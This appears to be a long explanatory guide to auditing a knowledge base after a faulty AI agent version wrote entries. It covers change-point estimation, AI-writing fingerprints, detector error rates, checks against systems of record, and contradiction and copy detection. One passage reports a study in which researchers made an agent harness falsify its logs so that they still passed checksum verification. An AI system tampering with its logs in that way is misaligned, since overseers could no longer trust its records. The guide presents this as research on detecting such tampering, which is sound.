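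The formula covers one write, but an entry may have had several. If three writes changed a record in the window and each had a 30% chance of coming from version 8, the chance that version 8 made at least one of them is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This assumes the writes are independent. If one customer's conversations always went to the same version, the chance is lower.

These numbers don't measure the chance that an entry is wrong. Wikipedia lets editors use timing to help justify removing text, but deleting all 12,000 entries here would also delete about 8,400 that version 8 did not write.

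### Estimating when a fault began

Sometimes nobody knows when the errors started, because release records are missing or the fault may be older than the suspected version. The company can then check a random sample of entries from each week against evidence and look for the point at which the error rate jumped. Statisticians call this change-point estimation.

For example, the invented company has another agent that summarises customers' account histories. Every customer gets each new version on the same day, but the release log is lost. Staff check 25 summaries from each of eight weeks and find that 26 of the 200 are wrong. They then consider each possible break between weeks and calculate the error rate before and after it. To compare the breaks, they work out how probable the observed results would be if those two rates were the true ones:

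*L* = *p₁*^*x₁* × (1 − *p₁*)^(*n₁* − *x₁*) × *p₂*^*x₂* × (1 − *p₂*)^(*n₂* − *x₂*)

Here *n₁* is the number of summaries checked before the break, *x₁* is the number of those that were wrong, and *p₁* is *x₁*/*n₁*. The symbols with a 2 are the same quantities after the break. The last column is each *L* divided by the highest *L*, so the best break scores 1.

| Week | Wrong, of 25 checked | Error rate up to and including this week | Error rate after this week | Fit of a break after this week |
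|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 14% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 17% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 4% | 18% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 4% | 22% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6% | 24% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 6 | 9% | 24% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 5 | 11% | 28% | 0.004 |
| 8 | 7 | 13% | – | – |

The fault most likely began at the end of week 4, when the error rate rose from 4% to 22%. A break after week 5 fits the data about a fifth as well, and breaks after weeks 2 and 3 are unlikely but possible. A cautious company would begin its search window at the start of week 3. It could then check more summaries from weeks 3 to 6 and, if that narrows the start date to within a few days, look for a matching change in emails or code history.

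A constant error rate of 13% fits about 2,400 times worse than the best break. This comparison slightly favors the break, because the calculation picked the best of seven. A fairer test shuffles the 200 results among the weeks a few thousand times and counts how often a break at least as strong appears by chance.

Differences between writers can be large enough to find in this way. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two methods of writing memories for the same 11 scripted users. A two-stage method made 4.0 errors per audit and a single-call method made 8.5, although the researchers had not yet measured how well their auditor agreed with people. The two-stage method also used about 4.6 times as many tokens, so the model provider's usage log would probably also show a switch between the two, with an exact date.

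The method works less well when errors increase gradually. In the running example, version 8's share of traffic grew from 10% to 60% over five weeks, so errors among agent-written entries would have grown with it. The best-fitting break would probably fall in the middle of the rollout, after version 8 had written hundreds of entries.

Errors can also accumulate without any new version. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) followed several memory systems through 200 successive updates. Between the first update and the last, Mem0's memory quality fell from 54.80% to 10.33% and MemGPT's from 63.47% to 7.93%, with both declining at every measurement in between. The calculation always returns a best break, even for data like these, so it helps to check whether the error rate is fairly level in the weeks on each side of the break. If it is, a sudden change is plausible.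 If the rate climbs steadily throughout, a new version is a less likely explanation.

### An audit of 10,134 memories

*mem0-vigil-recall* (jamebobob, 2026) describes a personal AI agent for which the model writing its memories changed on a known date. The agent ran on a modified copy of Mem0 for 32 days, from 23 February to 26 March 2026. A small model, gemma2:2b, extracted memories from conversations for the first 20 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, did so for the last 12. The developer, jamebobob, reviewed all 10,134 entries, judged 97.8% of them to be junk, and posted the results as issue 4573 in Mem0's public tracker. According to *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision*, only 224 entries survived the clean-up, and 38 of those needed no changes.

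The rate differed between the two models. The documentation of Jamgate, a filter for agent memory, gives the audit's share of junk in Claude Sonnet 4.6's batch as 89.6%, on a page hosted by the software-security site Socket. If the 224 surviving entries are the only ones the developer did not count as junk, that batch contained at most about 2,150 entries, because 10.4% of a larger batch would exceed 224. The small model would then have written at least 7,900 entries, with a junk rate between 97.8% and 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12 days make up more than a third of the period but would account for at most about a fifth of the entries, so dividing the total by days would have given a poor estimate of how much each model wrote.

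These figures are one user's judgement of one set-up. Jamgate's documentation lists duplicates, trivia, passing chatter and outdated states among the rejected entries, so "junk" does not mean false. jamebobob writes that commenters on the issue disputed parts of the audit. Jamgate's developer adds that the weak model dominates the headline figure, and that a Mem0 maintainer has since described changes, released in April 2026, aimed at these problems. The issue is now closed.

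The audit still shows the limits of searching by date. Someone who blamed only the small model would have deleted the entries from the first 20 days and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6's batch, even though the developer rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. Jamgate's documentation also describes 808 entries claiming that the user preferred the text editor Vim, which nobody in that system used. The extraction model invented the preference once, and the software kept re-extracting it from the agent's own memories. A later version can pick up such a claim too, so when the company confirms that an entry from the window is wrong, it should search later entries for the same claim.

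## Recognising agent-written entries by style and metadata

Dates can't show whether an employee, version 7 or version 8 wrote an entry if they were all saving entries in the same weeks, so the next clues have to come from the entries themselves. A fingerprint is a trait of wording, formatting or metadata that makes one author more likely than another. Metadata fingerprints come from the software that saved the entry, and stylistic ones come from whoever wrote the text.

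### Metadata fingerprints

| Fingerprint | Example | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Client identifier | The save request names the agent's software library instead of a web browser | Several prompts, or a script, may use the same library |
| Edit summary | Hundreds of changes have the same comment, "Updated from resolved ticket" | A script with a fixed comment |
| Leftover markup | Asterisks surround words that should be bold, because the agent wrote in Markdown (a plain-text formatting notation) and the knowledge base doesn't support it | An employee pasted text from a chatbot |
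| Write burst | One account saves six records within two seconds | A bulk import |
| Field order | A stored record lists the phone number before the name, as in the agent's tool, while the staff's web form puts the name first | Another program that uses the same order; some databases also discard the original order |

These traits are usually stronger evidence than style because a program leaves them in the same form whatever the topic. They also work on a field that holds a single word. Sometimes they identify the program's version. For example, if the developers added a "confidence" field to the save tool when they released version 8, version 7 can't have created a record with that field.

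A marker is only useful if other authors rarely leave it. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) looked for signs of AI in 6,618 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) whose listed authors were people. Of these, 334 (5%) contained an explicit sign that an AI tool had helped, such as a line naming the tool. General lines such as "Co-authored-by" appeared in 14.7%, but programmers also add those for human colleagues, so counting them would have roughly tripled the estimate of AI use. The invented company can check how often each marker appears in entries from before it had any agents.

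Metadata describes the act of saving, so it can be wrong about the author when someone copies text from elsewhere, but the copied text keeps its style. Wiki Education, which teaches new Wikipedia editors, describes such cases in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Its detection software flagged several students' practice pages because the students had copied AI-written sections from existing Wikipedia articles.

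### Wikipedia's field guide to AI writing

Wikipedia's volunteers have collected stylistic signs on an advice page, Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, with examples from real edits. As of October 2026, the page lists these as the most common signs in new AI-generated text, apart from unambiguous ones:

- Markdown formatting
- edit summaries written by AI
- disclaimers about which sources are available or how to use them
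- vague statements of connection, such as calling someone "associated with" a company's leadership when they were its chief executive
- stock phrases that emphasise sources and media coverage

The last sign is largely specific to encyclopedias, where writers have to show that a subject is notable. The other four could easily appear in a support knowledge base, although the guide warns that some of its signs may not apply outside Wikipedia.

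The guide also lists words that language models overuse, grouped by period and model. A selection:

| Period | Model | Overused words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate, boasts |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |
| Mid-2026 onwards | GPT-6 | clearer, dependable, practical, quietly, steady |

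The periods are approximate, and one or two of these words may be a coincidence. According to the guide, a large number of them in one edit is among the strongest signs of AI use, and the mix of words varies between chatbots. Grok, for example, overuses "causal" and "empirical", and still overused "underscore" in 2026. ChatGPT and DeepSeek usually write curly quotation marks, and Gemini and Claude usually write straight ones, but Microsoft Word also makes quotation marks curly.

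If the company switched to another developer's model when it released version 8, differences like these might show which version wrote an entry. The vocabulary lists are too coarse for this because each covers about a year or more. Version 8 was live for six weeks in the spring of 2026, so version 7 probably falls under the same list.

A company can make a better list from its own entries. It can take 200 entries that version 8 certainly wrote, identified by save commands in transcripts, and compare them with 200 from version 7 and 200 from employees. Phrases from the agent's own instructions will probably be more distinctive than general AI vocabulary. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* suggests searching for several suspicious words from the same period at once, then finding the edit that introduced the text. If that edit is from before 2023, AI almost certainly didn't write it,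 which the guide says happens "startlingly often".

The company should ask employees not to tidy up odd wording during the search. Wikipedia warns its editors that fixing only the visible signs of AI writing can make it harder to detect and leave more serious problems in the text.

### How well people and detectors recognise AI text

The best human results come from a 2025 preprint on how well frequent ChatGPT users spot AI-generated text. According to Wikipedia, the preprint's expert readers recognised 90% of the AI texts and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. Participants who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance. In a 2025 study of German theses, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, and another 2025 study found that people did no better than guessing. A company should therefore test its reviewers on entries with known authors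 before relying on their judgement.

Detection software has a similar range. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 101,940 human and machine texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Many earlier tests asked a model to write a whole article from one simple prompt. *WETBench* instead had models write a section's first paragraph, summarise an article and make biased text neutral, as Wikipedia editors might ask them to. For the first task, the model received the titles, up to ten questions that the paragraph should answer, and relevant material from a web search. This is similar to an agent drafting a help article from support tickets.

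Detectors trained on labelled examples averaged 78% accuracy, while those that needed no such training averaged 58%. One probable reason is that the machine texts were closer to human writing than those from open-ended prompts. Some commercial products may do better. Wikipedia's clean-up guide credits the best detectors with more than 95% accuracy, but says that nobody should use a detector as the sole evidence against an editor. A high score is also not a valid ground for speedy deletion on Wikipedia. Paraphrasing can mislead detectors, and so can text from models that were not covered in their training.

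### How often a flag is right

A flag is a reader's or detector's judgement that AI wrote an entry. How often flags are right depends on the base rate, the share of entries that AI wrote before anyone tested them:

*chance that a flag is right* = *h* × *b* / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of AI-written entries that get a flag, and *f* is the share of human entries that get one by mistake. With the expert readers' 90% and 3.3%, the results for 10,000 entries are:

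| Share written by AI | AI entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 327 | 22% |
| 5% | 450 | 314 | 59% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 264 | 87% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 165 | 96% |
| 75% | 6,750 | 83 | 99% |

The clean-up guide on Wikipedia says that an expert who is right 90% of the time and tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. This overlooks the base rate, which is the share of the pages the expert looked at that AI wrote. With these error rates, the guide's estimate is correct only if that share is about a quarter. If it is 5%, about four of the ten accusations would be false, and if it is half, fewer than one in 25 would be. For readers like those in the German study, only 8% of flags would be correct at a 5% base rate.

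At the invented company, agents wrote about 9,000 of the 12,000 entries from the exposure window. Expert readers would flag about 8,200 entries as agent-written, nearly all correctly. However, only about 3,240 of the flagged entries would come from version 8, because version 7 also writes like an AI. A flag would raise the chance that version 8 wrote an entry from 30% to just under 40%, a small gain for reading 12,000 entries.

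Outside the window, a flagged entry may have come from an employee. People use chatbots to draft text and save it under their own names, as happened in at least 5% of the "human" pull requests. The company needs to know which agent version wrote an entry, and a general AI detector does not identify the version.

### Telling one agent from another

Research on coding agents is closer to the company's problem. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). It measured 41 features of each pull request, including the length of the commit messages (the notes attached to each saved change), the number of bullet points and links in the description, the density of comments in the code, and the time of submission.

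A classifier trained on four-fifths of the data identified the agents in the remaining fifth with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that agent that are correct. Codex dominates this average because it wrote 65% of the pull requests. Claude Code wrote only 458, and the classifier found 57% of them.

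*AgenTag*, published in August, used the same pull requests but first removed signs by which the agents identified themselves, such as product names, links and signature lines. It then used the title, description and commit messages to tell the agents apart:

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 with self-identification | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
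| Devin | 4,822 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Four of the five agents were still fairly easy to recognise from their habits. Recognising Claude Code depended heavily on its signature line, which the dataset's compilers had also used to find its pull requests. Its higher score is therefore partly circular, and 0.45 is the better estimate of how recognisable its style is.

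The agents differed mostly in how they described changes. In a sample with more equal numbers from each agent, the title, description and commit messages identified the agent with an F1 of 0.89, while the code alone gave 0.59. The same approach separated AI from human pull requests with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 from the title and description alone. It may also work on help articles and notes, which consist of descriptive text, but pull requests have more structure than most knowledge base entries.

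The two papers disagree about Codex, for a reason that matters to anyone making their own list of fingerprints. The January paper reported that Codex wrote unusually long, multi-line commit messages, but its method ranked features by how well they separated the agents, without showing whether an agent scored high or low on them. Ghaleb later measured this and found that Codex's commit messages were exceptionally short, with a median of 35 characters.

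Signature lines can also distort measurements of style. Of Devin's commit messages, 84% had several lines, but only 28% did once signature lines were removed. If version 8 added a standard footer to its articles, the company should remove it before comparing the length or layout of the text with version 7's. The footer can still be used separately to help identify version 8's articles.

### Two versions of the same agent

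Neither study tested whether two versions of one agent can be told apart. The five coding agents are different products with different instructions and often different models, whereas versions 7 and 8 might share a model and differ by a single sentence in the prompt.

Some indirect evidence suggests that an agent's style changes over time. When Ghaleb trained on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested on the latest 30%, Devin's F1 fell to 0.71. Devin's developers may have changed its model or templates during the roughly seven months the data covered, but a different mix of projects could also explain the drop. Either way, the company should build its fingerprints from entries written in the exposure window.

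If it saved the prompts and settings of both versions, it can test their styles directly:

1. Run versions 7 and 8 on the same 300 solved tickets, in a copy of the system, so that each ticket produces two articles.
2. Train a classifier on the articles from 200 tickets.
3. Test it on the articles from the other 100 tickets, where guessing would be right half the time.
4. If it does well, test it again on real entries whose version is certain, because the model provider may have changed the model since.

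A score close to 50% would mean that style does not help here, and the company should rely on dates and metadata. The result will depend on what changed between the versions. A new model or article template is likely to leave visible traces, while a change to the search settings may affect only which facts the agent finds. Version 8's articles may also be recognisable by something they lack. For example, if the developers accidentally deleted an instruction to write "not stated in the ticket" when information was lacking, that phrase would appear less often in version 8's articles.

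Suppose the test produces a fingerprint that marks 80% of version 8's entries and 10% of all others. Over the whole window, 77% of the entries it marks would be version 8's. That share would be only 39% in the first week, when version 8 wrote about 150 of 2,000 entries, and 87% in each of the last two weeks, when it wrote about 900 of 2,000.

### One-line entries

Much of a knowledge base consists of entries such as "Prefers contact by email" or "Contract renews in June", which have too few words for style to reveal much. Detector studies mostly concern longer texts. Quaremba and colleagues kept only paragraphs of at least three sentences for their paragraph-writing task. Wiki Education found that its detector was reliable on plain prose but sometimes wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, which contain bullet points and fragments. Wiki Education turned off alerts for those exercises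 and later began extracting the prose from each page before testing it.

Even short texts can differ between authors. Among coding agents, brevity was itself a sign of Codex. But the classifier read all of a pull request's commit messages together, and the company can likewise pool notes that one account saved in a single burst, since they probably have the same author. Suppose version 8 begins 60% of its notes with "Customer", and version 7 only 30%. One note that begins this way is weak evidence for version 8. In a burst of 40 notes, the company would expect about 24 such notes from version 8 or 12 from version 7, so a count of 23 would be strong evidence for version 8. This assumes that the notes cover a normal range of subjects.

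For a single short note that isn't part of a burst of entries, metadata is usually the only useful evidence of whether an agent wrote it. If the metadata is missing, the company should record the author as unknown.

### Estimating how much an agent wrote

A company can estimate how many entries an agent wrote even when it can't tell which ones. It needs to know how often a trait appears in the agent's entries and in everyone else's. The trait's frequency in the whole collection then shows the mix:

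*agent's share* = (*frequency in the collection* − *frequency in others' entries*) / (*frequency in the agent's entries* − *frequency in others' entries*)

For example, suppose the phrase "as discussed" appears in 20% of the notes that version 8 is known to have written and 5% of version 7's. The phrase is a poor way to classify individual notes, because four in five of version 8's don't contain it. The company searches 4,000 notes that agents saved in the window and finds the phrase in 440, or 11%. Version 8's estimated share is therefore (11 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 40%, or about 1,600 notes. Chance variation in the count alone gives a range of roughly 33% to 47%, and uncertainty about the 20% and 5% rates makes it wider.

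This checks the timeline, which also put version 8's share of agent traffic at 40%. If the estimate from the phrase had been about 57%, version 8 might have been saving twice as many notes per conversation as version 7.

The same formula corrects the results of an AI detector. Suppose a detector has the expert readers' error rates and flags 153 of 2,000 random entries from outside the window, or 7.65%. Applying that rate to all 38,000 entries would give an estimate of about 2,900 AI-written ones. The formula lowers the estimate to (7.65 − 3.3) / (90 − 3.3) = 5%, or about 1,900.

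When the share of agent-written entries is small, the estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. If the detector really flagged 5% of human entries instead of 3.3%, the estimate would drop from 5% to about 3%. The company should measure this rate on its own human-written entries, both old and recent. Wikipedia cites studies suggesting that people's language is becoming more like AI's, so entries from 2020 may understate today's rate of false flags.

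### Wiki Education's audit of past articles

Wiki Education did a retrospective search similar to the one the invented company needs. In 2025, its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran all 3,078 new articles that participants in its courses had created on English Wikipedia since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%.

None of the flagged articles predated ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that false flags were rare. Readers with a 3.3% error rate would have flagged about 100 of the 3,078 even if people had written every one. In a separate test, researchers gave Pangram student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, without the dates, and it classified all of them as human. Pangram later gave Wiki Education free access to its service, so the organisation is not an entirely independent judge, but others can easily repeat these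 tests.

About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the 178 articles. They expected many invented sources but found them in only 7%. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the stated information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education says most of the text it removed had seemed acceptable on a quick reading.

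The detector was a good way to choose which articles to check, but the organisation reports no similar review of the 2,900 unflagged articles, so we can't tell from the audit how much worse the flagged ones were. Also, a claim that fails verification may be true but have the wrong source attached.

Style is evidence of who wrote an entry, but its link to error depends on how the author worked. At the invented company, version 7 might write in the same style as version 8 but be much more accurate. An employee might also ask a chatbot to polish a correct article, which would give it an AI style without making it wrong.

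Wiki Education later took account of this difference. When its software detected AI text in a live article, staff removed the text, but it could be restored if the course instructor confirmed that it was accurate and found the specific facts in the cited sources.

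## Checking entries against systems of record

Dates, metadata and style help identify who wrote an entry. A company can also check whether an entry is true, whoever wrote it, by comparing it with a source it trusts more. Ding and colleagues point out that without provenance an audit can inspect only an entry's current value, not its history, and this test starts from the current value. It also finds wrong entries by employees, scripts and earlier agent versions, which a search for version 8's entries would miss. Its main weakness is that many entries have no trusted source to compare them with.

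### From cheap checks to costly ones

The company should start with the checks that a program can run on every entry in minutes:

| Check | A failure it would find | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formats and check digits | A date of 31 April | Whether a valid date is the right one |
| 2. Identifiers and links | A reference to ticket 48,113, which does not exist | Whether an existing ticket supports the entry |
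| 3. Rules between fields | A refund larger than the payment | Whether both amounts are wrong |
| 4. System of record | A price that differs from the billing system's | Anything the billing system does not cover |
| 5. Original conversation or document | A note that a customer prefers phone calls, when the transcript shows the opposite | Whether the customer or document was right |
| 6. Other entries | Two articles with different refund periods | Which of them is wrong |

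Check digits catch many invented numbers. An international bank account number includes two digits that a program can recompute from the rest, and about 99 in 100 made-up numbers fail this test. A checksum stored with an entry, such as the one Mem0 keeps, shows only whether the text has changed since the software saved it, so it can't catch an entry that was already false when saved.

LLM-Wiki, a system that writes linked wiki pages from source documents, follows a similar order. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how simple programs check its links, references and page structure after each batch, while a language model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. Links to missing pages made up 29.1% to 63.8% of the detected errors, depending on the collection, and malformed references another 18.9% to 28.5%. These figures probably make the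 errors look more harmless than they were, because a program finds every broken link but a language model misses some false claims.

Failing a quick check is a reason to add an entry to the suspect set, but it doesn't prove the entry is false. For example, somebody may have deleted the linked page after an agent correctly cited it.

### Comparing values that look different

Two records of the same fact often differ in wording or detail. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared answers from Wikipedia's tables and text with Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. For each question, a language model wrote a database query. A program ran the query, removed identifiers and other technical labels from the result, and matched names, dates and list items while allowing for aliases. Another language model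 sorted the unclear cases. With the largest of three query-writing models, the results were:

| Result | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 38.6% | "George II" and "George II of Great Britain" |
| Wikidata more detailed | 11.3% | A film's year, and its release dates by country |
| Wikipedia more detailed | 9.4% | A film's main cast, and only its lead actor |
| Both right at different times | 2.0% | The finale of a television series, before and after its renewal |
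| Different | 38.7% | Dakar's elevation as 22 m and as 10 m |

The last group, "different", contains both real conflicts and bad queries. For example, when asked for the most passing yards in one American football game, the system returned the name of the player who holds the record. With the smallest model, this group grew to 46.1%, although the facts were the same. One person checked 80 of the labels and agreed with all of them, but a label only describes how two answers differ, not which one is correct.

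The invented company can avoid most bad queries because it has customer numbers, which let its staff write one fixed query for each type of fact, such as the monthly price, and test it before running it on thousands of entries. They also need to decide which system is authoritative for each fact. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found many disagreements among web sources for share prices and flight times, which they had expected to be fairly clean.

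### The value on the day of writing

An entry that differs from today's record may have been correct when an agent wrote it. To separate outdated entries from errors, the company needs the value the system of record held on the day of writing.

Database designers distinguish valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the database stored it. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a store for agents that keeps both. It contrasts what was true in 2019 with what the system would have returned in March. The difference matters whenever people record a change late.

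Suppose a customer's monthly price rose from $40 to $45 on 1 April, but the billing team entered the new price on 3 April:

| Entry written | Price in the entry | True price that day | Billing system that day | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | $40 | $40 | $40 | Correct when written, now outdated |
| 2 April | $40 | $45 | $40 | Wrong, but copied faithfully from a late record |
| 10 April | $40 | $45 | $45 | Wrong when written |
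| 20 March | $45 | $40 | $40 | Wrong when written, correct today |

Three entries give the same figure, $40, but need different explanations. Comparing the entries with today's figure of $45 would flag all three and pass the fourth, which may be a misreading or may come from a conversation about the planned rise.

The lookup is easy if the system of record keeps old values. The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard database language, supports queries for a table's state at a given time, and *TOKI* (2026) applies them to agent memory. Under its rules, two facts contradict each other only if their periods of validity overlap, so an old address and a new one can both be kept. If the billing system keeps only current values, the company can look for the old ones in its change log, backups or invoices.

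The program should take the date of writing from the timeline described earlier, not from the last-modified date. If the timeline gives only an interval, the program should accept any value that held during it. This makes the test lenient, since both $40 and $45 would pass for an entry dated only to the six-week exposure window.

### A worked example with 12,000 entries

The invented company runs these comparisons on the 12,000 entries from the exposure window. Its program compares each entry with today's record and, where they differ, with the record on the day of writing:

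| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| No counterpart in any system of record | 6,600 |
| Counterpart last written by an agent's account | 600 |
| Identical to the record | 3,360 |
| Different only in format, such as "$1,200 a year" and "1200.00" | 620 |
| Different only in detail, such as "March 2027" and "14 March 2027" | 210 |
| Outdated | 340 |
| Still different | 270 |
| **Total** | **12,000** |

That leaves 4,800 entries with a counterpart that no agent wrote. A character-by-character comparison would report 1,440 of them (30%) as mismatches. After the program allows for differences in format, detail and date, 270 remain. Reading those takes about 23 hours at five minutes each.

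The staff find that 180 of the 270 entries were wrong when written. In 60 cases the program had looked up the wrong record, often because a customer had two contracts. In the other 30, the billing system was wrong and the entry was right. So only one in eight of the 1,440 mismatches was an error by the entry's author. If the company had overwritten all 1,440 with the billing system's values, it would have replaced 30 correct entries with wrong values and put data from the wrong record into 60 more.

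The 340 outdated entries also need new values, but they aren't evidence against version 8. An entry can match the system of record on price and still give the wrong refund period, so the company should record which statement matched.

The error rate in this group is 3.75% (180 of 4,800), but it may not apply to the 7,200 entries the program could not check. An agent that copies prices accurately might still invent details of phone calls, which the billing system does not record.

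### Going back to the conversation or document

If an entry has no counterpart in a system of record, the next best evidence is whatever its author read. For example, if a note records a customer's preference, someone can find the conversation and check whether the customer expressed it.

*Memory Is a Derivation* found that citations can be incomplete, so the search should cover more than the passages the agent cited. It should stop at the date the entry was written, because a customer's statement in May that they prefer email does not justify a note from March. Earlier memories drawn from the same conversations as the entry should not count as separate support.

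Evidence is harder to check when it is spread over many turns of a conversation. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model repeatedly judges whether a source supports a proposed memory. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, was 1.00 on a test with the evidence in a single passage and 0.58 on long conversations. The paper recommends the filter for documents and tool outputs, and warns that a model may consistently approve a plausible false claim when the source doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

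A match with the source shows that the author reported it correctly, but the source itself may be wrong. For example, a customer can misremember a contract date.

### Contradictions between entries

When neither a record nor a source is available, entries can still be checked for conflicts with each other. Comparing all 50,000 in pairs would take about 1.25 billion comparisons, so a system has to search for the entries most likely to conflict.

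Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built such a system, called CLAIRE. It works on atomic facts, which are short statements that make sense on their own and contain one piece of information. For each fact:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it.
2. The model reads the results and uses them to choose its next search, for up to ten steps.
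3. If names or terms are unclear, it looks up which person or place a passage means, or asks for an explanation of the term.
4. It gives the fact a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and lists the evidence for a person to review.

The search continues after it finds support, whereas fact-checking tools often stop there. In one fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia also conflict with something else in Wikipedia.

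CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia as contradictions, and people confirmed 23 of them. At least 3.3% of English Wikipedia's facts therefore contradict another statement in it (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true share could be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

The researchers also built a test set of 955 facts, 34.7% of them contradicted elsewhere, after filtering out most facts that had no likely conflict. On the half held out for the final test, CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. Its AUROC was 75.1%, meaning it ranked a contradicted fact above a consistent one about three times in four. A simpler system that searched once and made one judgement reached 73.0%. Both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably do better.

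More than half of the confirmed contradictions involved numbers, and 23.0% were differences of a single unit, often in a date. Many false alarms came from people who share a name. One article says Jonathan Browning was born in 1859 and another says 1805, but the articles describe a son and his father. Rounding and missing dates also misled the systems.

Human judgement was still necessary. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools, but annotators who received a prepared report on each fact still needed an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. If the invented company's 12,000 entries contain two facts each and Wikipedia's rates apply, a system like CLAIRE would flag about 1,500 facts, of which about 790 would be real contradictions. Reviewing the flagged facts would take 163 hours. The search for contradictions comes last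 because it requires this much review.

Older rule-based software is cheaper than language models but can be much less reliable. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), one such tool reported five contradictions in ten privacy policies, and all five were false alarms. Language models did better, but no combination of model and prompt found every true contradiction. Running two different prompts should find more, but it should also produce more flags to review.

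### When the agent also wrote to the system of record

If version 8 misread a contract and saved the wrong renewal date in both a customer note and the billing system, the note would pass a check against the billing system because the two dates match.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in the logs of AI agents. The program that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls also writes the log, so an auditor has only that program's account. The researchers made one such program falsify its logs in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or adding a sentence the model never wrote. They had protected the logs with linked checksums, but all 28 false logs passed verification.

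Comparing a program's log with a separate log kept outside the program exposed alterations far better than having a language model read the log. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 sound logs. One language model recognised 49% of the logs that researchers had altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the sound ones. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the sound ones.

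The company therefore needs to know who last wrote each value it uses as evidence. In the worked example, an agent's account was the last to write the counterparts of 600 entries. The staff should check these entries against something no agent could edit, such as a signed contract, the payment provider's statement or a form that the customer filled in. A backup from before 2 March can also help, if the fact has not changed since.

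### Copies that seem to confirm each other

An entry can also appear to have support because a second entry agrees with it, when the second is only a copy. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all of them, and sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Majority |
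|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS | Right |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc | Wrong |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | Right |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Wrong |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW | Wrong |

Without the two copies, a majority vote would be right about four researchers and tied on Carey.

Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, since there is usually one true value and many false ones. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, there are ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The chance that both sources give the true value is 64% if they are independent and about 77% if one copies the other. The chance that both give the same false value is 0.4% if they are independent and about 16% if one copies the other. Copying therefore makes a shared true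 value 1.2 times as likely and a shared false value about 40 times as likely.

The company can apply this by grouping entries that contain the same unusual claim and counting each group as one source. The 808 entries that the agent stored about a user's supposed preference for Vim were all copies of one invented claim. Entries may be linked indirectly, because a copy can itself be copied, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes. Where dates survive, the earliest entry in a group is the one to check first. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes a similar rule for new memories, in which a system reviews whether apparently separate observations depend on each other before storing them.

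### Entries with no counterpart

Whether a missing record counts against an entry depends on how complete the system is. The billing system lists every invoice, so a note about an invoice missing from it is almost certainly wrong. But if a customer database lists only some phone calls, a missing call doesn't show that a note about it is wrong. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with Wikidata. About 36% of the largest model's working queries returned nothing, and in some cases they inspected, the database lacked the fact, such as the publisher of a novel.

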